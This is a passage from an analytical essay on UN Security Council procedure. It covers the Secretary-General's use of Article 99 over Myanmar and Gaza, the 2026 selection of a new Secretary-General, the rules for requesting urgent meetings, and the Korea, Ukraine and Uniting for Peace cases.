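Without a lasting warning system, Secretaries-General have relied on informal contact. They can telephone the Council's President, as Annan's spokesman described in 2002. They have used their monthly lunches with the Council's members to raise situations that are not on the agenda. Their staff regularly ask to brief the Council under "any other business" during its closed consultations.

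These routes depend on Council members' cooperation to different degrees. A Secretary-General can make a phone call at any time. Horizon-scanning briefings depended more on Council members, who customarily initiated them and could stop doing so. For that reason, Sievers and Daws leave such briefings out of their list of possible uses of Article 99.

A letter to the Security Council is more forceful than a conversation, even when it does not mention Article 99. On 2 April 1993 Boutros-Ghali wrote to the Council about Srebrenica, a besieged Bosnian town that Bosnian Serb military authorities had cut off from further aid. His information came from the UN's refugee agency. Aid agencies and peacekeepers can partly make up for the UN's lack of an intelligence service, but only where the UN already works.

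Annan made a larger request on 28 June 2003, when he asked the Council to authorise a multinational force for Liberia, where a civil war was getting worse. He wrote that it was the second such initiative he had been compelled to take in recent months. The Council authorised a force on 1 August. Annan got roughly what Hammarskjöld had got for the Congo, though it took nearly five weeks instead of one night. Informal warnings can therefore work, but they do not trigger the duty to meet under Rule 3.

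### The Myanmar letter of 2 September 2017

António Guterres came close to invoking Article 99 in 2017, his first year as Secretary-General. On 25 August an armed group from the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, attacked government security posts in Rakhine State in western Myanmar. The army responded with such violence that more than 745,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh.

The Council discussed the crisis in closed consultations on 30 August but produced no statement. Sievers and Daws (2017), in *Writing to the Council about Myanmar, Secretary-General Guterres acts under Article 99*, point out that nobody proposed one, including the United Kingdom, which led the Council's work on Myanmar, and the United States. At a public meeting later that day to review the month's work, only France mentioned Myanmar.

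Guterres wrote to the Council's President three days later. He cited his "responsibility to engage in preventing the outbreak or escalation of conflict" and warned of a humanitarian catastrophe with implications for peace and security beyond Myanmar's borders. He urged the members to press for restraint and continued access for aid workers, but did not ask for a meeting.

Sievers and Daws initially classed the letter as a use of Article 99. They argued that the Charter gives the Secretary-General no other general mandate on peace and security, so the "responsibility" Guterres cited almost certainly came from that article. The UN had also published the letter, and Guterres had told reporters on 5 September that he had written "officially". But on 13 September he said, "I didn't invoke formally Article 99", and added that people sometimes gave formalities too much importance. He thought it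 mattered more that he had officially drawn the Council's attention to the situation and its effects on the region.

Guterres was right that the substance was close to Article 99, but formally invoking it could have supported a claim that Rule 3 required the President to call a meeting. His answer made that hard to argue. An open invocation, the first since 1989, would also have attracted more attention. Few people outside the UN noticed the letter. Sievers and Daws cite a *New York Times* column of 10 September in which Nicholas Kristof, apparently unaware of the letter, complained that world leaders had said far too little about the Rohingya.

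In late September the Council held its first public briefing on Myanmar since 2009, with Guterres as a speaker. In November it agreed on a formal statement, but it remained divided over anything stronger. An independent review in 2019 found that governments had not given the UN the political support it needed in Myanmar. Formally invoking Article 99 might have brought the public briefing forward by a few weeks, which could have mattered when people were fleeing every day. It probably would not have settled the disagreement about what to do, and most of those who fled had already left by the time the Council agreed on its statement.

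### What the 2026 candidates said

Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026. In April and June the General Assembly held public question sessions with six candidates to succeed him. Sievers and Daws report that each candidate was asked about being more active in the post, including through Article 99.

Rebeca Grynspan, a former vice president of Costa Rica who has led the UN's trade body, favoured an informal route that would not require Article 99. According to *Snap Reaction* by 1 for 8 Billion, a group campaigning for a better selection process, she would alert the Council to new crises by attending its informal consultations, where members can speak more candidly, as well as its formal meetings. In her opening speech, which appears in the United Nations' *Interactive dialogue with Ms. Rebeca Grynspan Mayufis*, she promised to "act before conflicts erupt, be the first to pick up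 the phone".

The Buenos Aires Times (2026) reported that Rafael Grossi, the Argentine head of the UN's nuclear agency, promised "constant dialogue" with Council members and said he would visit conflict zones. Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, wanted to protect the UN's presence in the field and its money for prevention, which would help supply early information. Macky Sall, a former president of Senegal, emphasised impartiality between rival powers.

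The June candidates also approached the job differently. Xinhua's *UNGA convenes 5th interactive dialogue with candidate for next UN secretary-general* (2026) reports that María Fernanda Espinosa, a former foreign minister of Ecuador, wanted a UN that "prevents crisis earlier". Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana's ambassador to the UN, opens her vision statement, *Reasserting, Reforming, and Rallying our United Nations*, with Article 97 of the Charter, which makes the Secretary-General the organisation's chief administrative officer.

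The Toda Peace Institute's *The Secretary General This Moment Demands* (2026) makes a bolder recommendation, that the next Secretary-General regularly invoke Article 99 and turn to the General Assembly when major powers ignore agreed rules and the Council cannot respond. Promising this would be risky for a candidate, since any of those powers with a permanent seat can veto the appointment. Hopes for a new Secretary-General are also a poor guide to what they will do in office. When Guterres was appointed in 2016, many people hoped that he would use Article 99, but he did not formally invoke it until December 2023.

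The Council had still not chosen anyone by 4 December 2026, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). In its tenth straw poll, an informal secret ballot, eleven of the fifteen members encouraged Grynspan's candidacy, but the four who discouraged it included two permanent members. Only eight members encouraged Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, but only one permanent member discouraged her. She entered the race on 21 October, months after the question sessions, and told Reuters she wanted to restore the UN's role as a diplomatic problem-solver (El Dahan, 2026, *Exclusive-Senior UAE diplomat Lana Nusseibeh enters race for UN chief*).

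The UN has not said what will happen if the post of Secretary-General is vacant on 1 January 2027. Some diplomats expect one of the under-secretaries-general to act as caretaker. The Charter does not specify whether a caretaker could use Article 99, and an official whom the Security Council had not recommended for the post would have a weak claim to summon it.

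## The Gaza letter of December 2023 and the vetoed ceasefire resolution

When Guterres formally invoked Article 99 on 6 December 2023, the Security Council had been arguing about the war in Gaza for two months. On 7 October Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that governed Gaza, had led an attack on Israel that killed more than 1,200 people and had taken about 250 hostages. Israel responded with massive air strikes and, from 27 October, a ground operation. During a seven-day truce in late November, Hamas and its allies released 86 Israelis and 24 foreigners. According to Security Council Report's *The Middle East, including the Palestinian Question* (2023), fighting resumed on 1 December, and Israel began a major offensive in southern Gaza, where most of the population had fled.

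The Council held eleven formal meetings on the question between the attack and the letter (United Nations, 2024), but it agreed on little. Four draft resolutions failed before one passed. The United States vetoed a Brazilian text that called for a pause in the fighting, and Russia and China vetoed an American one. (Sievers and Daws count seven drafts by this point, while the UN lists five.) Resolution 2712, which passed on 15 November, called for "urgent and extended humanitarian pauses" to let in aid. Guterres had been asking for more than that, a humanitarian ceasefire, since 18 October.

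### Two days from the letter to the veto

All times below are local to New York and come mostly from Security Council Report and the United Nations' live log, *US vetoes resolution on Gaza which called for ‘immediate humanitarian ceasefire’* (2023).

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 6 December, late morning | Guterres sends his letter to the Council's President, Ecuador's ambassador, who passes it to the members the same day |
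| Shortly afterwards | The United Arab Emirates (UAE) circulates a draft resolution demanding a ceasefire |
| Thursday 7 December, 11 a.m. | Deadline for comments on the draft |
| Thursday, 3.30 p.m. | Deadline for objections to a revised draft; the United Kingdom and the United States object |
| Friday 8 December, 10.05 a.m. | The Council meets to discuss the letter, with Guterres speaking first |
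| Friday, 12.10 p.m. | The members break off, and negotiations continue in private |
| Friday, 3.35 p.m. | The Council opens a second meeting to vote |
| Friday, 3.47 p.m. | The United States vetoes the draft |

According to Sievers and Daws, the UAE, the only Arab country on the Council, began work on its draft before Guterres sent his letter but waited until afterward to circulate the text. Al-Monitor (2023) reported that some people linked the letter's timing to the Emirati push for a ceasefire. It is unclear whether the two sides coordinated, but the timing suited both. Guterres had no vote, so he needed a member to turn his appeal into a resolution the Council could adopt. The UAE could present its draft as "acting upon" a letter from the head of the UN, which sounded less partisan than another Arab initiative.

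The negotiations were short, even for an emergency. On Thursday the UAE put its revised text under a silence procedure, which treats a text as agreed unless a member objects by a set time. Britain and the United States objected, but the UAE called for a vote anyway. It first wanted the vote on Friday morning, then accepted a delay to 5.30 p.m. for more talks, but the vote was later brought forward to 3 p.m. By then at least 97 UN members had co-sponsored the draft, all within 24 hours.

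Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted in favour, including China, France and Russia. The United Kingdom abstained, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

### An appeal about a war the Council already knew

Article 99 covers any matter that "may threaten" international peace and security. In his letter, which the United Nations (2023) published in full, Guterres instead raised a matter that "may aggravate existing threats to the maintenance of international peace and security". He could hardly have presented the war as a new threat, but he could warn that it would get worse. He expected public order in Gaza to break down soon, which would make even limited aid impossible and might drive large numbers of people into neighbouring countries. At Friday's meeting he added that the conflict had already spread to the West Bank, Lebanon, Syria, Iraq and Yemen, according to the UN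 Security Council's *9498th meeting* (2023).

The change of wording probably made no legal difference. Anything that aggravates a threat to peace also threatens peace, and Ecuador put the letter on the agenda as it would have any other invocation. But the wording does show that Guterres was using the article differently from Hammarskjöld in his letter on the Congo. Under Dorn's strict definition, which requires a matter new to the Council, the Gaza letter would not count as an invocation, even though Guterres named the article in his first sentence. The closest precedent is Hammarskjöld's appeal over Tunisia in 1961, when he also cited Article 99 to press for a ceasefire in a conflict that the Council was already discussing.

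Guterres did not ask for a meeting. Sievers and Daws note that the members had discussed the crisis in closed consultations only two days earlier, and conclude that he was drawing attention to the need to act. He also did not need Rule 3 to get the Council to meet. Russia's representative told the Council that Russia, China and the UAE had requested an urgent meeting because of the renewed fighting. Any one of them could obtain a meeting under Rule 2, so the Council would almost certainly have met that week without the letter.

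At the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing* on 6 December, a reporter told Guterres's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, that the letter contained nothing new and concerned a matter that already had the Council's attention. "Well, the point is to push a little bit more," Dujarric answered. He said Guterres wanted the Council to call for a humanitarian ceasefire and the combatants to agree to one. When another reporter asked whether the letter meant Guterres was dissatisfied with the Council, Dujarric replied that nobody had been heaping praise on the Council.

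Other reporters asked why Guterres had waited two months. Dujarric pointed out that people were asking both why the letter mattered and why it had not come sooner. He explained the timing by saying that the UN's aid operations and civil order were now at risk of complete collapse.

The UN had better information about conditions in Gaza than many governments because its own staff were there. Between 3 and 5 December, they could distribute aid in only one of the territory's five governorates. More than 130 UN staff had died, which Guterres called the largest single loss of life in the organisation's history. But UN officials had been giving the Council similar reports for weeks. Guterres was relying on how rarely Article 99 is invoked to make members and the public take more notice of information they mostly had already.

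### The case for a ceasefire and the American objections

The Arab states argued that aid could not reach people without a ceasefire. Mohamed Abushahab, speaking for the UAE, said the invocation "must be a tipping point", because fear of being killed kept aid workers from delivering the little aid that was getting in. Riyad Mansour, the Palestinian observer, said Israel was keeping the Council occupied with the number of aid trucks while the bombing continued. Egypt's representative, speaking for the Arab Group, described the Israeli campaign as collective punishment and genocide. He said civilians had a right to a ceasefire and did not need to ask for it as an act of pity, according to the United Nations' *‘Nowhere in Gaza Is Safe,’ Council Told Ahead of Key Vote* (2023).

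The results of resolution 2712 gave the Arab states reason to be impatient with calls for pauses. Russia's representative said the November truce had nothing to do with the resolution, because regional mediators had arranged it with Israel and Hamas. Guterres told the Council that conditions in Gaza had made it impossible to increase supplies as the resolution required.

The American representative, Robert Wood, said that diplomacy by the United States, Qatar and Egypt had helped to free more than 100 hostages and bring in much more aid. He thought another pause could follow quickly if Hamas agreed to release the women and civilians it still held. But he said an unconditional ceasefire would "leave Hamas in place, able to regroup and repeat what it did", and cited a senior Hamas official who had recently promised more such attacks.

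The UN Security Council's *9499th meeting* (2023) also records Wood's complaint that the UAE had rushed the drafting process and ignored nearly all the American suggestions. The text did not condemn Hamas's attack, mention Israel's right to defend itself, or encourage new humanitarian pauses. The United States had also wanted a line on Red Cross access to the hostages. The UAE did include a demand for their immediate and unconditional release.

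The United Kingdom said it abstained because the draft resolution did not condemn Hamas. France and Ghana regretted the omission but voted in favour. Switzerland also voted in favour, explaining that it understood a humanitarian ceasefire to be a pause of limited duration.

A condemnation might have won over the United Kingdom, but it probably would not have prevented the veto. The United States had opposed calls for a ceasefire since October. In its comments on the draft, it proposed replacing the central demand for a ceasefire with encouragement for "efforts to reinstate humanitarian pauses". Security Council Report identified that demand as the main point of disagreement and, on the day of the vote, thought adoption was unlikely.

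The complaint about haste is harder to dismiss. The UAE answered that after 63 days of war there was nothing left to say, but Brazil, one of the draft's co-sponsors, suggested after the vote that members try "a more effective negotiating process". The Council had also rushed its decision on the Congo in 1960, and the resulting resolution was vague. In 2023 the United States had another reason to vote no because of the haste, although more time would have helped only if the UAE had been willing to drop the word "ceasefire" or the United States to accept it.

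### Israel's criticism and the question of Sudan

Israel's ambassador, Gilad Erdan, called the letter proof of Guterres's "moral distortion and his bias against Israel" in a post quoted in Al Jazeera's *UN secretary-general invokes Article 99 on Gaza* (2023), and he repeated an earlier call for Guterres to resign. At Friday's meeting Erdan argued that a ceasefire had been in place on 6 October and that Hamas had broken it the next day. He said that another ceasefire would keep Hamas in power and that no diplomacy could free the hostages without military pressure. He also accused Hamas of inventing the casualty figures that UN officials were repeating.

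An article in JUSTICE, a journal for Jewish lawyers, made a milder charge of bias, criticising Guterres for concentrating on the effects of Israel's operations. Most of the letter is about conditions in Gaza, as would be expected in a warning about the collapse of aid there, but Guterres began with the killings and abductions of 7 October and called for the hostages' unconditional release. He did not mention the laws of war in the letter. At Friday's meeting he said that Hamas's indiscriminate rocket fire and use of human shields violated them, but that this conduct did "not absolve Israel of its own violations".

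Erdan's best argument was about consistency. He said no Secretary-General had invoked Article 99 over Ukraine, Syria or Yemen, although those wars had killed or displaced far more people. The Council was already dealing with Gaza as well as those conflicts, so its involvement could not justify treating them differently. Guterres could point to the speed of the killing and the unprecedented deaths among UN staff, and he told the Council that an "unprecedented situation" had led to his decision. But Article 99 depends on the Secretary-General's opinion and contains no test of whether he had applied it evenly.

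People with no sympathy for Israel's position could make a similar complaint about Sudan, where a civil war had begun in April 2023. Sievers and Daws report "some unease" that Guterres had not used the article for that conflict, which was getting much less of the Council's attention. Sudan is a more troubling comparison than Ukraine because a letter might have made the Council spend time on a war it was neglecting, whereas the Gaza letter could only add one more meeting to a long series. Five days before the Gaza letter, Council members had voted to close the UN's political mission in Sudan, as Just Security reported that week.

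A letter about Sudan might have been useful only early on. In October 2025, after reports of mass killings in the Sudanese city of El Fasher, a speaker told the Council that people had been warning about the city for months, according to a United Nations summary. The Council already had many warnings by then. The case for a letter is stronger for 2023, when more attention might still have affected whether governments kept a UN mission in the country.

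On the day of the letter, Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, had predicted such comparisons. In Just Security's *UN Secretary-General Invokes Article 99 in Letter to Security Council on Gaza*, he mentioned the war in Ethiopia as another crisis Guterres could have raised, and he expected people to demand further invocations. Sievers and Daws's list, which runs to June 2026, includes no invocation after the Gaza letter.

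### The General Assembly and the later resolutions

Two days after the veto, Guterres told a conference in Qatar that "geostrategic divisions" had paralysed the Council. He said its delayed response to the war had severely undermined its authority and credibility, according to Gulf News' *Guterres says UN Security Council ‘paralysed’ over Gaza* (2023). He promised to keep appealing for a ceasefire.

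On 12 December the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, resumed an emergency special session on the conflict. It demanded an immediate humanitarian ceasefire by 153 votes to 10, with 23 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Demanding Immediate Humanitarian Ceasefire in Gaza*. The Arab states had taken most of the wording from the vetoed draft. The UN General Assembly's *Protection of civilians and upholding legal and humanitarian obligations* (2023) took note of the Article 99 letter but left out the UAE's phrase about "acting upon" it. The resolution put political pressure on the parties but did not legally require them to stop fighting.

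The argument about Hamas continued in the Assembly. The United States proposed an amendment condemning the attacks of 7 October, and Austria proposed one stating that "Hamas and other groups" held the hostages. More states supported each amendment than opposed it, but neither reached the required two-thirds majority. Austria and the United States then voted against the resolution.

Support had grown since 27 October, when 120 states voted for an Assembly resolution calling for a truce. The Conversation notes that abstentions fell by about half between the two votes. The letter may have contributed to this. Sievers and Daws found that a "strikingly large number" of states praised it in the Assembly's debates on the veto, and the five Nordic countries had sent a joint letter of support on 9 December. But states that already wanted a ceasefire had an obvious reason to praise a Secretary-General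 who was asking for one. Between the two votes, thousands more people had also died and Israel had extended its offensive to the south, which would have moved many governments even without the letter.

The UAE then proposed another draft, on increasing and monitoring aid. Members postponed the vote several times from 18 December to keep negotiating, according to Security Council Report. They adopted the draft on 22 December as resolution 2720, with the United States abstaining. It did not demand a ceasefire. The Council first demanded one on 25 March 2024, in resolution 2728, for the month of Ramadan. The United States abstained again, and the fighting continued. In June 2024 the Council endorsed a ceasefire plan that the United States had put forward.

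Commentators give the letter little credit for this. Han (2023), in *UN Secretary-General Explicitly Invokes Article 99 Regarding Situation in Gaza*, thought it might encourage the Council to return to drafts that had failed. The UAE's text was in effect another attempt at a ceasefire resolution. Forti was more sceptical and turned out to be right in some detail. He predicted a meeting by the end of the week, a probable veto of the Emirati draft and a move to the General Assembly, with no practical effect on the war. He told Al Jazeera that the letter would not "fundamentally change the political calculation" of the Council's most powerful members.

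The American abstentions in December and March show that this calculation could change. But they came after long negotiations over weaker or more limited texts, as conditions in Gaza worsened and pressure on Washington grew from many sources. The letter was at most a small part of that pressure.

### Was it the first failure?

Ofodile, writing in JURIST, concludes that Article 99 "failed woefully" over Gaza. She says this was the first time the Council had not responded positively to an explicit invocation of the article. She contrasts Gaza with the Congo in 1960, Iran in 1979 and Lebanon in 1989, when the Council passed a resolution or at least issued a statement.

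The claim holds for that list, but Just Security and JUSTICE both count six earlier uses instead of three. If the warnings over East Pakistan in 1971 and Lebanon in 1976 are counted, they were worse failures than Gaza, because the Council held no formal meeting on either crisis for months. Ofodile's comparison does not cover them because they were not explicit invocations, though the 1976 warning may have been one, since accounts conflict on whether Waldheim named Article 99 in his unpublished letter.

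Whether Guterres failed also depends on how failure is defined. Article 99 and Rule 3 guarantee a meeting, and he got one within two days. Thirteen members also voted for the ceasefire he wanted, more than Pérez de Cuéllar would have needed in 1989 for the resolution he did not get. If the test is what happened outside the Council, Waldheim failed too, because Iran kept the American hostages for more than a year after the Council unanimously adopted a resolution telling it to release them.

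A narrower, more defensible claim is that Guterres was the first Secretary-General to invoke Article 99 explicitly to seek a decision that a permanent member had already made clear it opposed. In the earlier explicit invocations, no permanent member was determined to stop the Council's first response.

U Thant thought invoking Article 99 was useless when the Council had no real chance of agreeing, so he would have advised against the letter, and Ofodile thinks he "was probably right". But Guterres had less to lose than most of his predecessors. He was two years into his second term with no realistic prospect of a third, and Israel's government was already calling for him to resign. The United States could have vetoed the Emirati draft whether or not he had written the letter.

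## How urgent Security Council meetings are requested and how fast they happen

Most crises reach the Security Council when a government asks the Council's President for a meeting, not through a letter from the Secretary-General. The President consults the other members and sets a time. Council members can ask informally under Rule 2, while other states write under Article 35. In both cases, the President must call the meeting.

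Council members still put some requests in writing. According to Sievers and Daws, nine members sent a letter in December 2016 citing Rule 2 to request a meeting on North Korea, although the subject was already on the Council's agenda. The nine members probably expected opposition, since China had forced a vote on the same subject a year earlier.

### How soon the President has to act

Rule 1 lets the Council President call a meeting "at any time he deems necessary". It also limits the gap between meetings to fourteen days, but that is too long for a government that needs an urgent meeting. A UN review of the Council's practice found that it exceeded the limit twice between 2000 and 2003.

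The wording of a request matters more. *Procedural vote on new DPRK agenda item* (Sievers and Daws, 2015) describes a convention that is not in the rules. If a government asks for an "immediate" meeting, the Council generally meets within a day, and if it asks for an "urgent" one, within two days. If the request uses neither word, the Council meets when it finds the time appropriate. Members have not always followed this convention.

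A request without either word can take more than two weeks to produce a meeting, even when most members support it. On 5 December 2014, ten of the Council's fifteen members asked for its first meeting on human rights in North Korea. Chad, which held the presidency, convened it on 22 December, eleven working days later. The abuses had gone on for years, so the delay probably did little harm, but Australia and others remarked on it.

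A President may also schedule a meeting sooner than some members want. In May 2019 Russia asked for a meeting on a new Ukrainian language law, to take place one working day later. Ukraine's new president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, was to be inaugurated that same day, and six members wanted a later date. Indonesia, as President, had given other members the dates they wanted that month and did the same for Russia. When the Council met, only five members voted to go ahead. Sievers and Daws (2019), in *20 May 2019 meeting on Ukraine, requested by Russia*, conclude that the President must consult the members but may then choose the time. They add that, in practice, a President refuses a formal request altogether only if all the members agree the meeting should not take place.

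The rules on paperwork are more flexible. Under Rule 8, members should receive the provisional agenda at least three days before a meeting, but "in urgent circumstances" it can arrive with the notice of the meeting. UN staff now usually send it the day before, even when nothing is urgent (Sievers and Daws, 2019, *Which of the Council's Rules of Procedure have been implicitly modified*). Under Rule 26, documents are due 48 hours ahead, but the rule has a similar exception and the Council no longer commonly enforces it. The Council also publishes a monthly programme of work, but members can add to it at any time, and UN staff can announce an emergency meeting by email or telephone. Nothing in the rules prevents the Council from meeting on the day of a request.

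### Open meetings and closed consultations

A government asking for a meeting also has to decide how public to make it. Anyone can watch an open meeting, the UN publishes a full record, and states outside the Council can ask to speak. Closed consultations are informal talks between Council members, often with a briefing from a UN official, and they leave no official record.

Consultations are easier to arrange because the rules of procedure apply only to formal meetings, so nobody can force a vote on whether to hold them. Members may also speak more freely and change position without embarrassment. But the Council cannot adopt a resolution in consultations, and they are of little use to a government that wants to put public pressure on another.

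A formal meeting on a new subject also adds that subject to the list of matters before the Council, where it normally stays for three years after the last formal meeting on it. In 2014, Australia insisted on a formal meeting about North Korea, arguing that the abuses there were too grave to be handled on "an ad hoc or informal basis".

Members can still object to discussing a subject that is on the list, because the Council has to adopt an agenda every time it meets. Sievers and Daws wrote in January 2015 that members customarily stopped objecting to an item once the Council had voted to take it up. But China then objected to the North Korean item in 2015, 2016, 2017 and 2024, and lost the vote each time.

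### Korea, 24 to 25 June 1950

The Council's response to the invasion of South Korea shows how fast the ordinary route can be. North Korean troops attacked at about 4 a.m. on Sunday 25 June, which was 3 p.m. on Saturday in New York. The times in this table are in New York time and come mostly from the US State Department's *The outbreak of hostilities in Korea* and the UN Security Council's *473rd Meeting* (1950).

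| When | Hours since the attack | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 3 p.m. | 0 | North Korean forces attack |
| Saturday, 9.26 p.m. | 6½ | The American ambassador's first cable reaches Washington |
| Sunday, 2 a.m. | 11 | The State Department has approved a request for a meeting and a draft resolution |
| Sunday, 3 a.m. | 12 | An American diplomat reads the request to Trygve Lie by telephone |
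| Sunday, 2 p.m. | 23 | The Council meets |
| Sunday, shortly before 6 p.m. | 27 | The Council adopts a resolution |

More than six hours passed before Washington had official word of the attack. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, said in a speech four days later that the ambassador had waited until he was sure this was more than another border raid. North and South Korea had often raided each other, and the first reports to reach Seoul were confused (Acheson (1950), in *Act of Aggression in Korea*).

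After that the Americans moved quickly, largely because they prepared the decision at the same time as the meeting. A note to Acheson's *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Korea* (1950), a telegram sent that night, describes how officials drafted the resolution alongside the request for a meeting. They also told American embassies in the other Council members' capitals to press each government to send its representative instructions. The report that Lie had requested from the UN commission in Korea arrived in time for the meeting, which gave the members an account of the attack that did not come from the United States.

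The United States asked for an "immediate meeting" in its request, which appears in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, and the Council met eleven hours later, on a Sunday. Benegal Rau of India, the Council's President, suggested changing the agenda item from "Aggression upon the Republic of Korea" to "Complaint of aggression upon the Republic of Korea", which made it an allegation instead of a finding. The members accepted the change without a vote.

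The resolution called for an end to the fighting and a North Korean withdrawal. It passed by nine votes to none after about four hours, with Yugoslavia abstaining, according to Time's *United Nations*. The Soviet Union was absent because it was boycotting the UN over its refusal to replace China's Nationalist delegates with Communist ones. A Soviet representative could not have stopped the Council from meeting that afternoon but would very likely have vetoed the resolution.

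### How opponents block, rename or delay a meeting

Since 1950, opponents of a meeting have often objected at its start. Under Rule 9, the Council begins each formal meeting by adopting the agenda, so a member that objects to the subject, the title, the speaker or the date can ask for a vote then. *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) lists 32 procedural votes of all kinds up to August 2025. Of these, 19 were on adopting an agenda, and 14 of those 19 meetings went ahead.

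Nine votes are enough to overcome such an objection because the veto does not apply to the agenda. Abstentions alone can prevent a meeting. In March 2024 Russia wanted a meeting on the 25th anniversary of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. No member voted against it, but twelve abstained, so the meeting did not take place.

Russia requested four of the five blocked meetings. Western members lost the vote on the other one in March 2018, when seven members wanted the UN's human rights chief to brief the Council on Syria. *Procedural vote blocks briefing in formal Council meeting on human rights* (Sievers and Daws, 2018) reports that eight members voted in favour, one too few, after all three African members abstained. The human rights chief gave his briefing shortly afterwards at an informal gathering. Sievers and Daws considered the March vote the only procedural vote since 2000 whose result was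 not essentially predictable. Members often force a vote they expect to lose to put their opposition on the record.

Disputes about titles are usually resolved quickly. In November 2018, after Russian forces had seized three Ukrainian naval vessels, Russia asked for a meeting titled "Violation of the borders of the Russian Federation". Only four members voted for that agenda. The Council immediately opened another meeting on the same events under an existing title about Ukraine, without objection. A vague title can prevent a dispute. The Council has used "The situation in the Middle East" for meetings on Lebanon, Syria and Yemen.

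A new title does not help if members object to the subject. Three days after the Council refused to discuss the anniversary of the NATO bombing, Russia tried again under a different general heading and lost, with six votes in favor. A government that loses such a vote may still get to speak. At the blocked meeting of May 2019, the Russian representative spoke for about nineteen minutes. The British representative complained that this was "a substantive intervention on a meeting that is not happening".

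Members can also ask to adjourn a meeting that has already started. In February 2025 the United States circulated a draft resolution on Ukraine late on a Friday evening and wanted a vote on Monday. France, speaking also for Denmark, Greece and the United Kingdom, asked for one more day. The proposal failed with six votes in favor, three against and six abstentions, according to Security Council Report's *The Procedural Vote from 1992 on*, and the Council adopted the American text that afternoon. An adjournment, like an agenda, needs nine votes in favor, so abstentions have the same effect as votes against.

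For a permanent member, losing one of these votes may not matter much. In October 2017 Russia tried to put off a vote on extending an investigation into chemical weapons attacks in Syria. Only four members voted for the delay, and Russia then vetoed the draft.

### Ukraine, January to March 2022

In the months around Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Security Council argued over an agenda, met twice at night, failed to adopt a resolution because of a veto, and referred the matter to the General Assembly.

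In a letter dated 27 January, the United States told the Council's President that Russian troops on Ukraine's border threatened international peace. The Council met on Monday 31 January, the day before Russia took over the presidency from Norway. As soon as the meeting opened, Russia's representative objected that the request rested on speculation and that an open meeting was "megaphone diplomacy". China's ambassador also called for quiet diplomacy, according to Xinhua (2022). The American representative answered that her government had held more than a hundred private meetings in recent weeks and that it was time to talk in public. Ten members voted for the agenda, China and Russia voted against, and Gabon, India and Kenya abstained.

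The 31 January vote allowed the Council to discuss the crisis publicly more than three weeks before the invasion. No member put a resolution to a vote, and the discussion did not stop Russia. Quiet talks might not have stopped it either, since more than a hundred had already failed to resolve the crisis.

On 21 February Russia recognised two breakaway regions in eastern Ukraine as independent states. The Council met that evening at Ukraine's request. Ukraine was not a Council member, so it relied on Article 35 and on Article 34, which lets the Council investigate disputes. Six members supported the request, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022). Russia now held the presidency, but the Council still met in public to discuss Russia's conduct. A President who refused the request would have publicly broken Rule 3, with at least six members ready to object.

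The Council met again on the night of Wednesday 23 February. Guterres opened by appealing to Russian President Vladimir Putin to "stop your troops from attacking Ukraine" (UN News, *As Security Council meets on Ukraine crisis*, 2022). While members were speaking, Russia announced what it called a special military operation. Ukraine's ambassador, Sergiy Kyslytsya, told his Russian counterpart to give up the Council's presidency and asked for another emergency meeting (PBS, *U.N. Security Council schedules emergency meeting at Ukraine's request*).

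The Council was in session when the war began, so it could not have met sooner. The table gives the approximate time to each later step.

| When (New York) | Hours since Russia's announcement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 23 February, night | 0 | Russia announces its operation while the Council is meeting |
| Friday 25 February | About 45 | Russia vetoes a draft resolution |
| Sunday 27 February | About 90 | The Council calls an emergency session of the General Assembly |
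| Monday 28 February | About 110 | The Assembly session opens |
| Wednesday 2 March | About 160 | The Assembly demands that Russia withdraw |

The draft resolution of 25 February would have demanded that Russia stop its attack and withdraw its troops. Eleven members voted for it, Russia voted against, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, according to UN News' *Russia blocks Security Council action on Ukraine* (2022).

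Two days later the members voted on sending the matter to the General Assembly, and the result was identical, with the same three countries abstaining. This time the text passed, as resolution 2623, because calling an Assembly session is a procedural decision (UN, 2022). The same eleven votes had not been enough for the Council to tell Russia to stop.

### Uniting for Peace and the debate after every veto

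The procedure the Council used on 27 February dates from the Korean War. The Soviet Union ended its boycott of the Council in August 1950 and could then veto further resolutions on Korea. That November, the General Assembly adopted resolution 377, known as Uniting for Peace, which Interfax's *UNSC votes to convene UN General Assembly special session on Ukraine* (2022) identifies as the basis for the February vote.

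Uniting for Peace applies when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. The Assembly must then consider the matter immediately. If it is not in session, any nine Council members or a majority of UN members can request an emergency special session, which can meet within 24 hours of the request. The Assembly can recommend, but not order, collective measures, including the use of armed force after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

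In 2022 the emergency special session opened the morning after the Council's vote, within the 24-hour limit. That limit applies only to the opening. The debate had more than a hundred speakers and lasted until Wednesday, when 141 states voted to demand a Russian withdrawal, five voted against and 35 abstained.

Resolution 377 did not require Ukraine's supporters on the Council to wait from Friday to Sunday before calling the session. A group of governments with both texts ready could hold the two votes on the same day. Skipping the first vote would be harder, because the procedure depends on the Council having failed due to a disagreement between permanent members, and the clearest way to show that is to let one of them veto a draft. A majority of UN members could request a session without a procedural vote in the Council, but that now takes 97 governments instead of nine.

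In April 2022 the General Assembly adopted resolution 76/262, an initiative led by Liechtenstein, without a vote. It requires the Assembly's President to call a debate within ten working days of any veto in the Security Council, unless the Assembly is already holding an emergency special session on the same situation. The permanent member that cast the veto gets priority on the list of speakers, so it can explain its veto.

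Unlike most ways of getting states to meet, this debate happens without any government requesting it. A small country does not have to offend a powerful one by asking, and the powerful country's friends cannot quietly persuade everyone to drop the matter. The resolution makes casting a veto more politically damaging, which may discourage some vetoes, but the Assembly does not have to decide anything at the end of the debate. Ten working days is also normally two weeks, so Uniting for Peace is much faster in an emergency.

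### Whether the meeting or the decision takes longer

The Security Council usually takes longer to decide than to convene, even when no permanent member objects. For example, the Soviet Union was still absent when the Council held its second meeting on Korea, on Tuesday 27 June 1950. The United States proposed that UN members help South Korea repel the attack. The Council met at 3 p.m., but Egypt and India had no instructions from their governments.

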